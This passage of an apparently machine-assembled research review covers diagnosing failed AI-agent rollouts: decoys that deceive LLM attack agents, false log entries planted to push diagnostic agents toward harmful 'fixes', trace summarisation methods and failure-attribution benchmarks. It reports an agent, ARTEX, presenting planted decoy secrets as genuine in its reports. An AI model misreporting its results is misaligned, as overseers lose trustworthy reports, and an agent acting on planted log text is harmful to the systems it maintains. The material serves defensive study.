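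Older work used small simulated networks and no language models. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, 2021) added decoys and honeypots to a Microsoft simulator and tested them against attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Newer studies mostly train the defender. *Network and Device Level Cyber Deception for Contested Environments* (2026) rewards the defender for redirecting attackers to honeypots and for keeping them there. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) includes a honeypot and a fake system program among the defender's possible actions, and calls the gap between simulators and real networks one of the field's two largest open problems.

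A learner can also draw false conclusions from watching others. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), an observer tries to infer from a team's behaviour which member matters most. When the team deceives strongly enough, the observer on average picks a decoy, whose true rewards are 1% of a real member's.

None of these studies trained a language-model attacker among decoys, but judging by the AgentSnare results, such training could go wrong. The benchmark's grader recorded no real success in the 180 runs, so all 724 claims of success were false. An agent that saved its own claimed successes as lessons would fill its memory with descriptions of a machine that doesn't exist. GRPO with the grader's verdict as the reward would avoid those false lessons, but it wouldn't teach the agent to avoid decoys either, because every group would contain only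 failures.

### Faithful to the log, false about the world

A diagnosis is faithful if everything in it follows from the trace, and true if it matches what happened. A faithful diagnosis is usually true, because the trace usually records what happened. On a deceptive system, a diagnosis can be faithful but false even when the diagnoser makes no mistake.

The test server returns a planted string, so the agent never has the real secret. But the trace shows a request, a reply containing a plausible secret, and a rejected submission. A diagnoser might conclude that the agent retrieved the secret at step 12 and then submitted it in the wrong format. A reviewer who compared this diagnosis with the trace line by line would approve it, because every part has support in the trace. A fix based on this diagnosis would send the next rollout back to the decoy.

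"At step 12 the server returned a string in the right format" is faithful to the trace and true. The diagnosis goes wrong when it treats that observation as a fact about the server. Checking the trace exposes errors that a diagnoser makes without being misled, such as inventing a step, but it doesn't expose this one, because the trace accurately records a deliberately misleading response.

ARTEX made the same kind of error in its own reports. In 30 of 120 attempts at defended applications, 110 of which were valid, it reported a planted secret as genuine. It had no working attack in 20 of those 30. In five reports it called one item a decoy and presented another planted item as real. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted no planted secret in 80 runs. Roh and colleagues told both agents to distrust convenient shortcuts. The cause of the difference in results is unclear because the agents differed in model,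 scaffold and prompt, and each attempted each task only once per defence.

### Planted text that reaches the diagnoser

An opponent can also target whoever reads the log. Logs routinely record text that outsiders supply, such as usernames typed into a login form. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that the adversary therefore writes part of any log a language model will read. Decoys increase this risk because they attract attackers, who can leave text that a defender's model will later read.

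Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether false log entries could mislead agents that diagnose faults in running software. Using only what an ordinary outside user can do, they planted false explanations for an error in the logs of three test applications, each with a harmful "fix". In 180 trials with two agents and two models, the agent adopted the planted fix 90% of the time. The newer model, GPT-4.1, adopted it less often than GPT-4o (84% against 96%). Both models are now old, and these rates may not hold for current ones.

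Planted instructions that simply told the agent to ignore its task and do something else failed every time, even in the set-up that had been easiest to fool. The agents identified them as malicious in about half of the cases and mostly ignored them in the rest. A false cause looks like the answer the agent is already looking for, and it contains no order to refuse.

The agents also made the false explanations more convincing by looking up true details, such as the exact version of the server software, and adding them to the diagnosis. A reviewer who checked these details would find them correct, which makes the invented cause look better supported than it is.

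False records can mislead a learning system without any persuasive text. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates. An attacker reports false failures for safe libraries and false successes for a malicious one, and the agent begins to recommend it.

### How well the defences hold up

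The ways around the theorem suggest using a second channel that the opponent doesn't control. In a benchmark, the verifier is such a channel if it checks the real target. Elsewhere, the agent needs another independent way to confirm what it sees. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) also uses independent confirmation to help an agent tell decoys from real hosts.

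A result is hard to confirm independently from inside the target. Once the router in the Gingerbread House experiment has identified an attacker, it sends every later request from that client to the copy, so repeated confirmations from the copy add no independent evidence. Consistency checks can still expose a careless decoy. ARTEX began treating one page as suspect because the page always returned the same secret, even for requests that should have failed. However, AgentSnare keeps its record of invented facts so that its decoys pass such checks.

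Treating returned text as data and never as instructions is a sensible rule. It would block planted commands, though Pasquini and colleagues found that models already resist plain ones. It would not block false explanations, because they are data.

Their own defence identifies, before deployment, which log fields can contain text from outsiders, and replaces that text with neutral labels before the agent reads it. When they repeated the experiment with this defence, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agents diagnosed real faults about as well as before. The defence can miss text that has no regular structure or is in a field the initial search didn't find. It also relies on the assumption that outside text is of little use for diagnosis, which is reasonable for faults in one's own software. But in the trace of an attack on an unfamiliar server, nearly everything informative comes from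 the server, so masking it would leave the diagnoser with only the agent's own commands.

When a report records the source of each claim, a reader who learns that one claim is false can see which others came from the same source and may also be false. The record doesn't show whether a source is reliable in the first place. In one run, ARTEX found a password in a file, tried it, and concluded from the failed login that it was a decoy. It then reported a secret key from the same file as genuine. If the report had listed the file as the source of both, the failed login would have given readers a reason to doubt the key too.

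Agents are not yet good at keeping such records. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tested eleven models on investigating simulated intrusions and citing the log records behind each finding. On average, the models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attacker's recoverable actions but cited enough for only 25.0%.

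## From execution log to failure report

The simplest way to get a diagnosis is to give a model the whole trace of a failed rollout and ask what went wrong. Most systems shorten or reorganise the trace first, because raw traces are long and repetitive, and the cause of a failure may lie far from the point where it becomes visible. However, the shortened version may leave out the detail that explains the failure.

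### Why raw traces make poor input

In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) collected 102 failed attempts by coding agents to fix or extend real software. The average trace had 52 steps of about 5,600 characters each, or nearly 290,000 characters in total. Three traces did not fit into the context of the model diagnosing them. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

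Observations made up three quarters of the text in the coding traces, and much of this was routine output. Creating one file, for example, could return a listing of every folder in the project. On a defended server, the observations may be much shorter but more repetitive, such as forty lines of "connection reset" and one line that differs.

Traces also contain many mistakes that did not cause the failure. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three people mark every mistake in 50 failed traces. They found 381, or nearly eight per trace, but only one in each trace was the decisive step. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205. Another 104 persisted to the end, and 22 were never repaired but had no effect. A model that reports the first mistake it finds will therefore often report one that the agent later fixed.

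The decisive step can also come long before the visible failure. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that repairs proofs about computer programs. In one failed rollout, a repair module kept running until time ran out. The module seemed to be at fault, but an earlier module had sent it a problem it was not suited to solve. A diagnoser that read only the last few steps would have seen the loop but missed the decision that started it.

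### How CyberEvolver shortens a trace

CyberEvolver produces its diagnosis in two stages. A model first condenses the trace into a summary, and a second prompt turns that into a report. In the main text of their paper, Fan and colleagues describe the first stage like this:

1. Split the trace into windows of ten steps and summarise each window with the previous window's summary at hand.
2. Keep the agent's actions exactly as it wrote them, along with critical details such as version numbers, memory addresses and passwords. Compress only repetitive reasoning and unimportant output, so that fifty lines of installation messages become one.
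3. Where an output is important but too bulky to shorten, write a placeholder with a short description. A program then finds the original output by its step number and adds it to the summary, for up to three outputs per trace.

The placeholders prevent errors that a model may make when retyping a long block of numbers, because a program copies the block instead. The model still has to identify the important output, because the program restores only what the model has marked.

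The paper's appendices contain the detailed procedure and the prompts, and they differ from the main text on three points:

| Choice | Main text | Appendices |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | Kept exactly | Left out of the summary |
| Outputs restored in full | At most 3 per trace | At most 5 per trace |
| Order of the windows | In sequence | In sequence according to the prose, in parallel according to the pseudocode |

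It is unclear which version produced the published results, and each choice would lose something different.

Leaving out the actions saves a lot of space when the agent writes long scripts. Fan and colleagues justify this by saying that the same text also appears in the agent's source files. That may be true of saved scripts, but a command that the agent typed once exists only in the trace. Without it, the diagnoser can't check for a mistyped address or a wrong option. The summariser is prompted to reconstruct what the agent intended at each step, but this is little help with a typo, because the agent intended to type the correct command.

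With a limit of three restored outputs, the diagnoser gets only a short description of the fourth and fifth. A higher limit can make the raw output much longer than the summary. The starting agent cuts off an observation only after 100,000 characters, so five observations could add half a million characters, more than an average trace in Wang, Xie and Huo's collection. The total may also exceed the limit, because the pseudocode restores every placeholder it finds, and a model working on one window has no count of the placeholders used in the others. In the worst case, a 30-step rollout with three windows would end up with fifteen restored outputs.

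Summarising in sequence lets a fact from step 4 reach the model that summarises step 25, but it can also carry mistakes forward. Summarising in parallel is faster and keeps a mistake inside its own window, but each model receives only its own ten steps and a preview of the ten before. The model that summarises steps 21 to 30 has no information about step 4, so it may compress an output at step 25 that step 4 had made important. The merged summary still covers both steps but lacks the detail lost in that compression.

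Other systems are more selective about what they compress. *TraceSIR* (2026) shortens only thoughts, actions and observations that exceed a length limit, so a typical one-line command is left unchanged. Qi and colleagues keep three versions of every step. Their system reads the step under examination in full, the two before it at medium length and the rest in outline.

*Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) proposes giving each field in a trace one of four treatments: keep it exactly, summarise it, replace it with a pointer to the stored original, or drop it. If the pointer might not recover the original, the system keeps the exact text. The method shortens what a working agent sees, but this safety rule would also suit a diagnoser.

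Some evidence suggests that even a reasonable summary loses information that affects decisions. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) measured how much compressing an agent's history changed its next actions. The change was smallest when the latest update stayed in its original form (0.149 on the study's measure of divergence), larger when a summary replaced it (0.233), and largest when it was missing (0.289).

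### Facts, inferences and rival explanations

CyberEvolver's second prompt specifies a report in four parts: confirmed facts, the agent's best moves, a ranked list of weaknesses and a final assessment.

A confirmed fact needs a quotation from the log or a pointer to a specific output. An inference is an explanation based on facts, and it needs a falsifier, which is evidence that would show it to be wrong. "The server closed the connection three times" is a fact. "A filter closed the connection because of the input" is an inference, and it would be less likely if the server also closed the connection on an ordinary request.

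Other projects use similar rules. The summary prompt in *GenMem* (2026) forbids the model to invent tools, sources or evidence. It also includes a separate field for weak evidence and requires a "low-evidence" label on any rollout that contains only a final answer. Qi and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which their system accepts an error only if the model can quote both the agent's mistaken statement or decision and the text it contradicts, such as an instruction or an earlier result. This should remove many invented errors, but it may also remove real ones when the contradicting evidence is missing from the trace.

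For each weakness, Fan and colleagues prompt a model to identify where it shows up, how many steps it wasted, and when the agent first had a sign that it should change course. The model also gives one root cause and a counterfactual, which is the most plausible next step forward if the agent had not had the weakness. It then assigns a priority: P0 for whatever stopped progress at the end of the rollout, P1 for a major detour, and P2 for a minor problem. A mistake that the agent corrected can't be P0 unless it came back and was still holding the agent up at the end. This rule is sensible because agents repair many mistakes on their own.

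Before writing anything, the model has to check whether the agent's plan could have worked. It checks the time and data limits, the agent's permissions, the form of input the target accepts, and which signals could have confirmed progress. An impossible plan late in the rollout is a leading candidate for P0, even if the agent never detected the problem.

The model must also propose two rival explanations for the final obstacle, say what would disprove each, and choose between them only if the evidence clearly supports one. This is meant to let the next changes to the scaffold cover both possibilities. But the instructions conflict. They ask for the rival explanations in a list of internal checks that the model should not include in its output, and the template for the final assessment has room for only one explanation, so a model that follows the template will leave the other out.

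That would be a serious loss when feedback is hidden. The prompt also defines a falsifier as evidence in the existing log that would disprove the inference. If either cause would have produced the same log, the log contains no such evidence, and only a new probe can supply it.

The diagnoser's input is also described inconsistently, as the summary in the main text but as the full execution log in the prompt. If the diagnoser actually reads the summary, a quotation "from the log" may be the summariser's own wording, and the diagnoser could repeat an error in the summary as a confirmed fact.

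### What the progress score is for

The report ends with a progress score from 0 to 100. The model estimates how thoroughly the agent explored the target, whether it found a specific weakness, how close it came to using that weakness, and how far it got towards the final goal. The prompt gives no weights for combining these four estimates.

Fan and colleagues use the score only to rank agents of the same generation and choose which to develop further. This lets them rank attempts that have all failed, which they couldn't do with the verifier's verdict. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect the choice. If the best two of three agents are selected, scores of 35, 40 and 80 lead to the same choice as 5, 60 and 61.

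A model that overrates agents can therefore misdirect the search only if it overrates some more than others. For example, an agent that spent its rollout inside a decoy may appear to have found and exploited a weakness, so it could outrank an agent that correctly ignored the decoy and found nothing.

How much the diagnosis as a whole contributes is hard to isolate, because when Fan and colleagues removed it, they also replaced the summariser.

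### A worked example

In the following invented log, an agent has to fetch today's report from a test service that doesn't respond. The table leaves out the agent's reasoning.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the service's notes | "Reports can take up to 40 seconds to prepare." |
| 2 | Request today's report, wait limit 5 seconds | No reply |
| 3 | Repeat the request, wait limit 5 seconds | No reply |
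| 4 | Write the date in another format, wait limit 5 seconds | No reply |
| 5 | Request yesterday's report, wait limit 5 seconds | No reply |
| 6 | Request the clock page on the same machine, wait limit 5 seconds | The current time |
| 7 | Request today's report without charts, wait limit 5 seconds | No reply |
| 8 | Submit "The service is blocking me" | Failed: no report submitted |

A careful summary merges the repeated steps but keeps the details of the actions:

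| Steps | Summary | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The notes allow up to 40 seconds for a report. | Fact |
| 2–5, 7 | The agent made five requests for reports, each with a wait limit of 5 seconds, and got no reply. | Fact |
| 4, 5, 7 | The agent was looking for a form of request that the service would accept. | Inference |
| 6 | The clock page on the same machine replied. | Fact |
| 8 | The agent submitted an explanation instead of a report and failed. | Fact |

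The first line is a fact about the notes. Whether reports really take that long is a separate matter, since the notes could be out of date. A report based on this summary might look like this:

| Part | Finding | Status | Evidence or falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The agent never waited more than 5 seconds for a report. | Fact | Steps 2–5 and 7 |
| Confirmed | The notes allow up to 40 seconds. | Fact | Step 1 |
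| Confirmed | The machine answered a different request. | Fact | Step 6 |
| Weakness (P0) | The agent changed the request three times but never the wait limit. | Fact | Steps 4, 5 and 7 |
| Root cause | The agent took silence for a refusal. | Inference | Wrong if its tool did not allow a longer wait |
| Counterfactual | With a longer limit, the agent would probably have received the report at step 2. | Inference | Wrong if a 60-second wait also gets no reply |
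| Hypothesis 1 | The reports were not ready within 5 seconds. | Inference | Unlikely if a 60-second wait also gets no reply |
| Hypothesis 2 | A filter dropped every request for a report. | Inference | Wrong if the same request gets a report after a longer wait |
| Progress score | 20 out of 100 | Inference | Useful only for ranking against other attempts |

Both hypotheses predict no response after five seconds, so the log can't show which is correct. The only test that could distinguish them is a new request with a 60-second limit, which the agent never sent. Leaving the wait limit unchanged was therefore a mistake under either hypothesis, which is why it deserves top priority.

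Now suppose the summariser drops the wait limit. The second line of the summary becomes "The agent made five requests for reports and got no reply", which is still true. A diagnoser that reads this next to the 40 seconds in the notes will probably assume the agent waited long enough. The lack of replies then seems to rule out the first hypothesis, although the agent never tested it. The report blames a filter, and the P0 weakness becomes the agent's failure to find a request that the filter would let through. The next agent follows this advice by trying more variations, and gives up on each one after five seconds.

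The labels don't prevent this problem, because every line marked as a fact in the second report is true and the only error is a missing line.

In this log, the wait limit appears only in the actions. If CyberEvolver works as the main text describes, it would keep the limit. If it works as the appendix describes, the limit would remain only if the summariser happened to include it when describing what the agent was trying to do.

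### STRACE: following dependencies backwards

Chang and colleagues' system, STRACE, selects parts of the trace according to how the agent's components depend on one another. It works on many rollouts at once and has four stages:

1. A model reads the agent's source code and lists its modules and the connections between them. A data dependency means that one module uses another's output. A control dependency means that one module decides whether another runs.
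2. A program goes through all the traces and records which modules reported errors, which rollouts failed and which sequences of modules kept recurring. STRACE groups similar failures and picks a few traces from each group.
3. For each selected trace, STRACE starts at the module where the failure surfaced and follows the dependencies backwards, discarding every step that could not have influenced the failure. A model then looks for the origin of the failure in what remains.
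4. STRACE groups the failures by origin and writes general advice into the instructions of the modules responsible.

To find the most harmful errors in the second stage, STRACE estimates, for each module i,

$$P(\text{task fails} \mid \text{module } i \text{ reports an error})$$

If a module reported errors in 20 rollouts and 18 of those rollouts failed, the estimate is 90%. This is only a correlation, and a module that runs mainly when a task is already going badly will get a high estimate even if it works well.

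The third stage is a form of program slicing, a technique that programmers use to find the code that could have affected a faulty result. The slice is

$$C = \{\,v : v \rightarrow^{*} v_m\,\}$$

where v_m is the step at which the failure surfaced, and the arrow with a star means that a chain of dependencies leads from v to v_m. If an agent explored three independent ideas and one of them crashed, the slice leaves out the other two, however recent they are.

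In the proof-repair system, STRACE selected 25 traces from 200 training cases, five for each of five modules where failures appeared. It attributed 12 of the 25 failures to an earlier step in a different module. These attributions come from STRACE itself, but they suggest that fixing the module where the failure appeared would often have been the wrong repair.

Chang and colleagues also removed one component at a time and measured how many tasks the improved agent solved:

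| Version | Tasks solved | Cost of improving the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 48% | – |
| Full STRACE | 56% | $2.96 |
| Without the dependency graph | 48% | $5.10 |
| Without selecting traces | 46% | $8.45 |
| No slicing, failing module only | 54% | $2.88 |
| No slicing, full trace | 54% | $5.93 |

Removing trace selection nearly tripled the cost, but the differences in success are harder to interpret. All the percentages are even numbers, which fits the set of 50 test tasks that Chang and colleagues used in a related experiment. If this was the same set, slicing made a difference of one task.

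In another experiment, they damaged the dependency graph before running STRACE. Removing a quarter of the connections lowered the success rate from 56% to 54%, but adding 10% false connections raised it to 62%. There is no obvious reason why false connections should help, so the six-point difference may well be random variation. The losses of eight and ten points in the table are only slightly larger.

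In the main experiment, STRACE raised the success rate of the proof-repair system from 42.5% to 58.5%, while a method that summarised whole traces raised it to only 45.3%. Both methods used the same model to write the improvements, but the summary method also lacked STRACE's other components, so the gap can't all be due to summarising.

STRACE needs access to the agent's code, which a developer usually has. It can't graph the inside of an unfamiliar server. It also has less structure to use when the agent is a single model in a loop, like CyberEvolver's starting agent, because almost every step depends on the one before.

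Slicing may also miss information that the agent ignored. Suppose that one module in the worked example reads the notes and another sends the requests, but the scaffold never passes the notes from the first to the second. The graph might then have no connection between them, so the slice would drop step 1, and the 40 seconds with it, even though the missing connection was the real fault.

### EnactOpt: diagnosing before summarising

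*ENACTOPT* (Feng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses the trace before summarising it, the reverse of CyberEvolver's order. It improves agents that control simulated robots or carry out household tasks in a text-based world. It can edit the agent's written guidance and the code that selects the model's input at each step.

A model examines the rollout one decision at a time. For each decision, it sees the previous action and its result, the complete input that the agent received, the action that the agent chose next, and what that action led to. It then assesses three things:

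- whether the result of the previous action reached the agent intact
- whether the agent used it sensibly
- what the new action achieved

If the information never reached the agent, the code that selects its input may need fixing, but if the agent received the information and ignored it, the problem may be in the written guidance. Feng and colleagues treat these explanations as ideas for revision, "not causal proofs", and the diagnosis includes any uncertainty.

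This would work well on the invented log. The comparison at step 2 would set the 40 seconds in the notes against the five seconds the request waited. The agent's full input would also show whether it still included the notes when the model chose the limit. If the agent had read the notes twenty steps earlier, the comparison would depend on whether they were still in that input.

A second model then combines the separate diagnoses into a summary of the whole rollout. It gets the task, the outcome and all the diagnoses in order. Neither it nor the model that edits the scaffold gets the raw trace. This ensures that a model examines each step in detail before the details are discarded, but the later models can't check a diagnosis against the original. If the first model misreads step 2, the summary will repeat the error, even though it cites the correct step.

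Feng and colleagues tested their components on a robot-arm benchmark. They improved the agent on 30 training tasks, then tested it on 240 tasks under familiar conditions and 680 under changed ones, such as less direct instructions or unfamiliar textures.

| Version | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before improvement | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| Outcomes only, no step-by-step diagnosis | 62.1% | 41.6% |
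| Diagnosis, but no rules for editing | 56.3% | 41.0% |
| Guidance and code edited separately | 63.3% | 50.9% |
| Full EnactOpt | 63.8% | 55.7% |

The diagnosis made a difference of only four tasks out of 240 under familiar conditions, but 96 out of 680, or 14 percentage points, under changed conditions. One would expect this if bare outcomes led to fixes that suited the training tasks, while the diagnoses led to fixes for more general problems.

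That difference is too large to be explained by the choice of test tasks, but results may also vary considerably between runs of the improvement process, and the table doesn't show that variation. The diagnosis was also not enough on its own. Without the editing rules, which called for small, specific changes and a list of behaviour worth preserving, the agent did worse than it had before the improvement process. None of these tests gave the summariser the raw trace, so they don't show whether withholding it helps or hurts.

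### Keeping the raw trace within reach

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) suggests that withholding the trace can make a system harder to improve. Its coding agent repeatedly rewrites the scaffold of another model. The researchers varied what the agent could see of earlier attempts on a text classification task. When it saw only the code and scores, its median scaffold reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding written summaries barely changed this (34.9%), but access to the raw traces raised it to 50.0%. The best scaffold reached 41.3% with scores, 38.7% with summaries and 56.7% with traces.

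Developers don't have to paste whole traces into a prompt. In Lee and colleagues' largest setting, testing a single scaffold could produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, far more than a model can read at once. The coding agent searched the files with ordinary command-line tools and opened the parts it wanted. The experiment tested only one kind of summary, so a more careful one might have worked better.

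Wang, Xie and Huo's TrajAudit shortens the trace by replacing each observation with a marker unless it contains a code change or a word such as "error" or "fail". The diagnoser reads the shortened trace and can open any replaced observation by its step number. It found the exact decisive step in 52.0% of failures with this shortening and 38.2% without it.

The keyword rule suits software that reports its own errors, but it works less well when a failure produces no error message. In the invented log, it would hide all five "No reply" results, because they contain none of the usual error words. It would also hide the notes about the 40 seconds. The five-second limits would stay visible, because TrajAudit doesn't hide actions. A diagnoser could then reopen step 1 to check whether five seconds was long enough, and it would find the answer there.

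## Finding the step that caused a failure

Wang, Xie and Huo needed to know which step had caused each failure in order to score TrajAudit. Failure attribution is the task of finding that step and, in a team of agents, the agent that took it. A developer can use a correct answer to decide where to make a change, but the answer depends on a claim about what would have happened if that step had been different.

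### The decisive step

Most research in this area uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Let Z be 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one, and let τ^(t) be the failed rollout with its mistake at step t corrected and nothing before that changed. The decisive step is then

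$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

The invented log from the previous section can't show whether the first request for a report (step 2) is decisive. The step is decisive if the agent only needed to wait longer, but not if a filter dropped every such request.

The answer also depends on what happens after the correction. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agents continue on their own from the corrected step. Agents behave partly at random, so the same correction may lead to success in one run and failure in the next, which makes "would have succeeded" a matter of probability.

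### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent has to add up two invoices and report the total in euros. The table shows which step is decisive under each version of the definition. The last column assumes that the agent would repeat any later mistake.

| What happened | If everything later goes right | If the agent carries on by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread an invoice at step 3 and used an old exchange rate at step 7 | Step 3 | None |
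| It opened the wrong invoice at step 2, replaced it with the right one at step 4, and used an old exchange rate at step 7 | Step 2 | Step 7 |
| It asked the right service for the exchange rate, but the service was faulty and returned an old one | None | None |
| Someone had deleted one of the invoices before the agent started | None | None |

When two mistakes each make the total wrong, correcting only one doesn't fix it. If the definition assumes that everything later goes right, only step 3 counts as the cause, and a developer who improves only the reading of invoices will still get wrong totals. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the target as the smallest set of steps that would produce the right answer if all were corrected, which here is steps 3 and 7. But the researchers tested their system on a benchmark that lists one step per failure, so in practice it names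 only one. They also acknowledge that some failures may come from many interacting errors and have no small set of causes.

Under the literal definition, step 2 is to blame even if the agent repaired the mistake, which is clearly unhelpful. It is harder to say which step to blame when the agent could have repaired the mistake but didn't. Suppose the wrong invoice had another company's name on it, and the agent overlooked this at step 4. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, but step 2 counts as the cause because it came first. A check at step 4 might be the better fix, since it would also catch wrong invoices that reached the agent for other reasons.

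When the exchange-rate service is faulty, a step is decisive only if the agent could have found the right rate elsewhere. Jin and colleagues' definition of a decisive step therefore requires a feasible correction. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to check whether a correct alternative was available at that step. Both systems still name one of the agents' steps for every failure, so they would attribute the service's fault to an agent.

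Because of the missing invoice, no action could have produced the right total. If the verifier accepts "one invoice is missing" as an answer, the mistake was reporting a total. If it accepts only a total, the failure has no decisive step.

### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failures by 127 teams of agents. The tasks are real-world questions with known answers. In 126 of the failures, an algorithm put together a team for the question, and these logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps.

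Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes on each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed those until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways for a language model to find the decisive step:

- Whole log at once: the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
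- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4o as the judge. "Short" means the logs from the algorithm's teams and "long" means those from Magentic-One.

| Procedure | Judge knew the right answer to the question | Agent, short | Step, short | Agent, long | Step, long |
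|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | – | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | No | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Whole log at once | Yes | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | No | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Step by step | Yes | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Binary search | No | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| Binary search | Yes | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

A judge that read the whole log named the agent responsible for the failure about half the time, but rarely the step that caused it. When the judge wasn't given the task's correct answer, all three procedures found the step in short logs less often than random guessing would. Qi and colleagues' counts suggest that a judge that stops at the first mistake will often pick one the agent later corrected.

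Giving the judge the right answer helped most on short logs, where it raised the accuracy of the step-by-step method from 15.3% to 25.5%. It didn't help in three of the step-level results, although Zhang and colleagues write that it helped in every case. On short logs, the accuracy of the whole-log method fell from 13.5% to 12.5%. On long logs, the accuracy of the step-by-step method fell from 8.8% to 7.0%, a difference of one log, and that of binary search stayed at 6.9%.

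Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and was close to zero for all three procedures on logs of 93 to 130 steps. On these long logs, the whole-log judge still picked a step within five of the correct one 43% of the time.

When the judge first read the whole log to name an agent and then checked only that agent's steps, it found the exact step in 12.3% of the long logs, compared with 7.9% with the step-by-step procedure alone. The combined procedure used about nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

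Individual verdicts can be unreliable but still useful in aggregate. All three procedures correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures, so a developer could use them to decide which agent to improve first.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted several of them directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). Claude Opus 5 found the exact step in 50.8% of short logs and 35.7% of long ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52.4% and 35.7%. The percentages imply test sets of about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a single long log changes a model's score by 3.6 percentage points.

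### Following an error through the log

A mistake often causes a failure through later steps that are reasonable in themselves. Deng and colleagues give an example in which a team has to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieves a correct table at step 12. Another compares the rankings at step 16 but leaves out one film, so the answer at step 19 is five instead of six. A judge that looks only for wrong statements may choose step 19. To identify step 16 as the cause, it has to trace the wrong number back and check each step against the information that step received.

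FALAT and DeFA both trace such links, which they infer from the log. STRACE, described in the previous section, gets its links from the agent's source code.

FALAT begins by having a model write down how the task should go, based on the question, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer. The model doesn't see the steps at this stage, because a run can be consistent from start to finish and still rest on an early mistake. FALAT then works through the log:

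1. It summarises the log at several levels of detail and marks suspicious steps.
2. It labels the links between them. A later step may build on an earlier one, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error.
3. It drops steps whose effects never reached the final answer, such as mistakes that an agent corrected.
4. It takes the three likeliest steps and has a model judge whether correcting each one would have produced the right answer, then compares the winner with its neighbours.

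The last check is counterfactual, but Rafi and colleagues have a model imagine the corrected run instead of executing it. Their best results were 46.0% on short logs and 29.1% on long ones, with a different model for each. In an ablation with a smaller model, leaving out the summaries lowered the results by 10 percentage points on short logs and 5 on long ones.

DeFA builds two graphs. The first records how steps use one another's output. A program can match the links that follow from the log's format, such as the link between a tool request and its result. A model supplies the others, such as the link between a calculation and the earlier page its number came from. The second graph starts from suspicious events and shows where each error came from and whether later steps adopted, amplified or corrected it. A model then chooses the decisive step.

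Deng and colleagues combine the results for the two parts of Who&When, which total 184 logs. DeFA found the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of the logs, depending on the model. With the same models, the best of Zhang and colleagues' three procedures found it in 31.5% to 37.5%.

The second graph's links seem to account for much of this. When Deng and colleagues hid them from the final judge but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The right step was among the candidates in 83% of logs, so most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong candidate. In long logs, with 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the right step only 17.2% of the time.

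### Checking steps against rules

Another approach is to work out what constraints a correct run would have to satisfy and look for violations. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to generate these constraints, then checks them at every step and lists each violation with the evidence for it. A second model uses this list to choose the decisive step and a category of failure.

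For the invented log, a suitable constraint would be "wait at least as long as the notes say a report can take". Step 2 would be the first to violate it. A developer could easily check this verdict because it includes the rule, the step and the evidence. But AgentRx would miss the mistake if the model didn't generate the rule, and no rule about the agent's behaviour would reveal that a filter had dropped the request.

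Barke and colleagues also labelled 170 failed runs from 11 kinds of task, including incident management and work with files and websites. They report that AgentRx was on average 75% better than earlier methods at finding the step that caused a failure. AgentRx's advantage was smaller when Deng and colleagues ran it on Who&When with newer models. It found the exact step in 35.9% to 39.7% of logs, compared with 31.5% to 37.5% for binary search.

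### Reading a model's internal states

The methods above all rely on what a model writes, whereas ReCast uses the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it reads. Jin and colleagues ran each log through Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and averaged the hidden states over each step. Decisive steps looked much like the others in these averages, so the researchers selected the model's most informative layers and trained a small network to rank the steps, using 1,496 labelled failures and 1,044 successful runs.

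ReCast found the exact step in 45.4% of short logs and 33.3% of long ones. It had not trained on Who&When, but it needed step labels for its own training runs. On the fuller logs from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, it scored 35.7% and 27.0% on the two parts that Jin and colleagues used.

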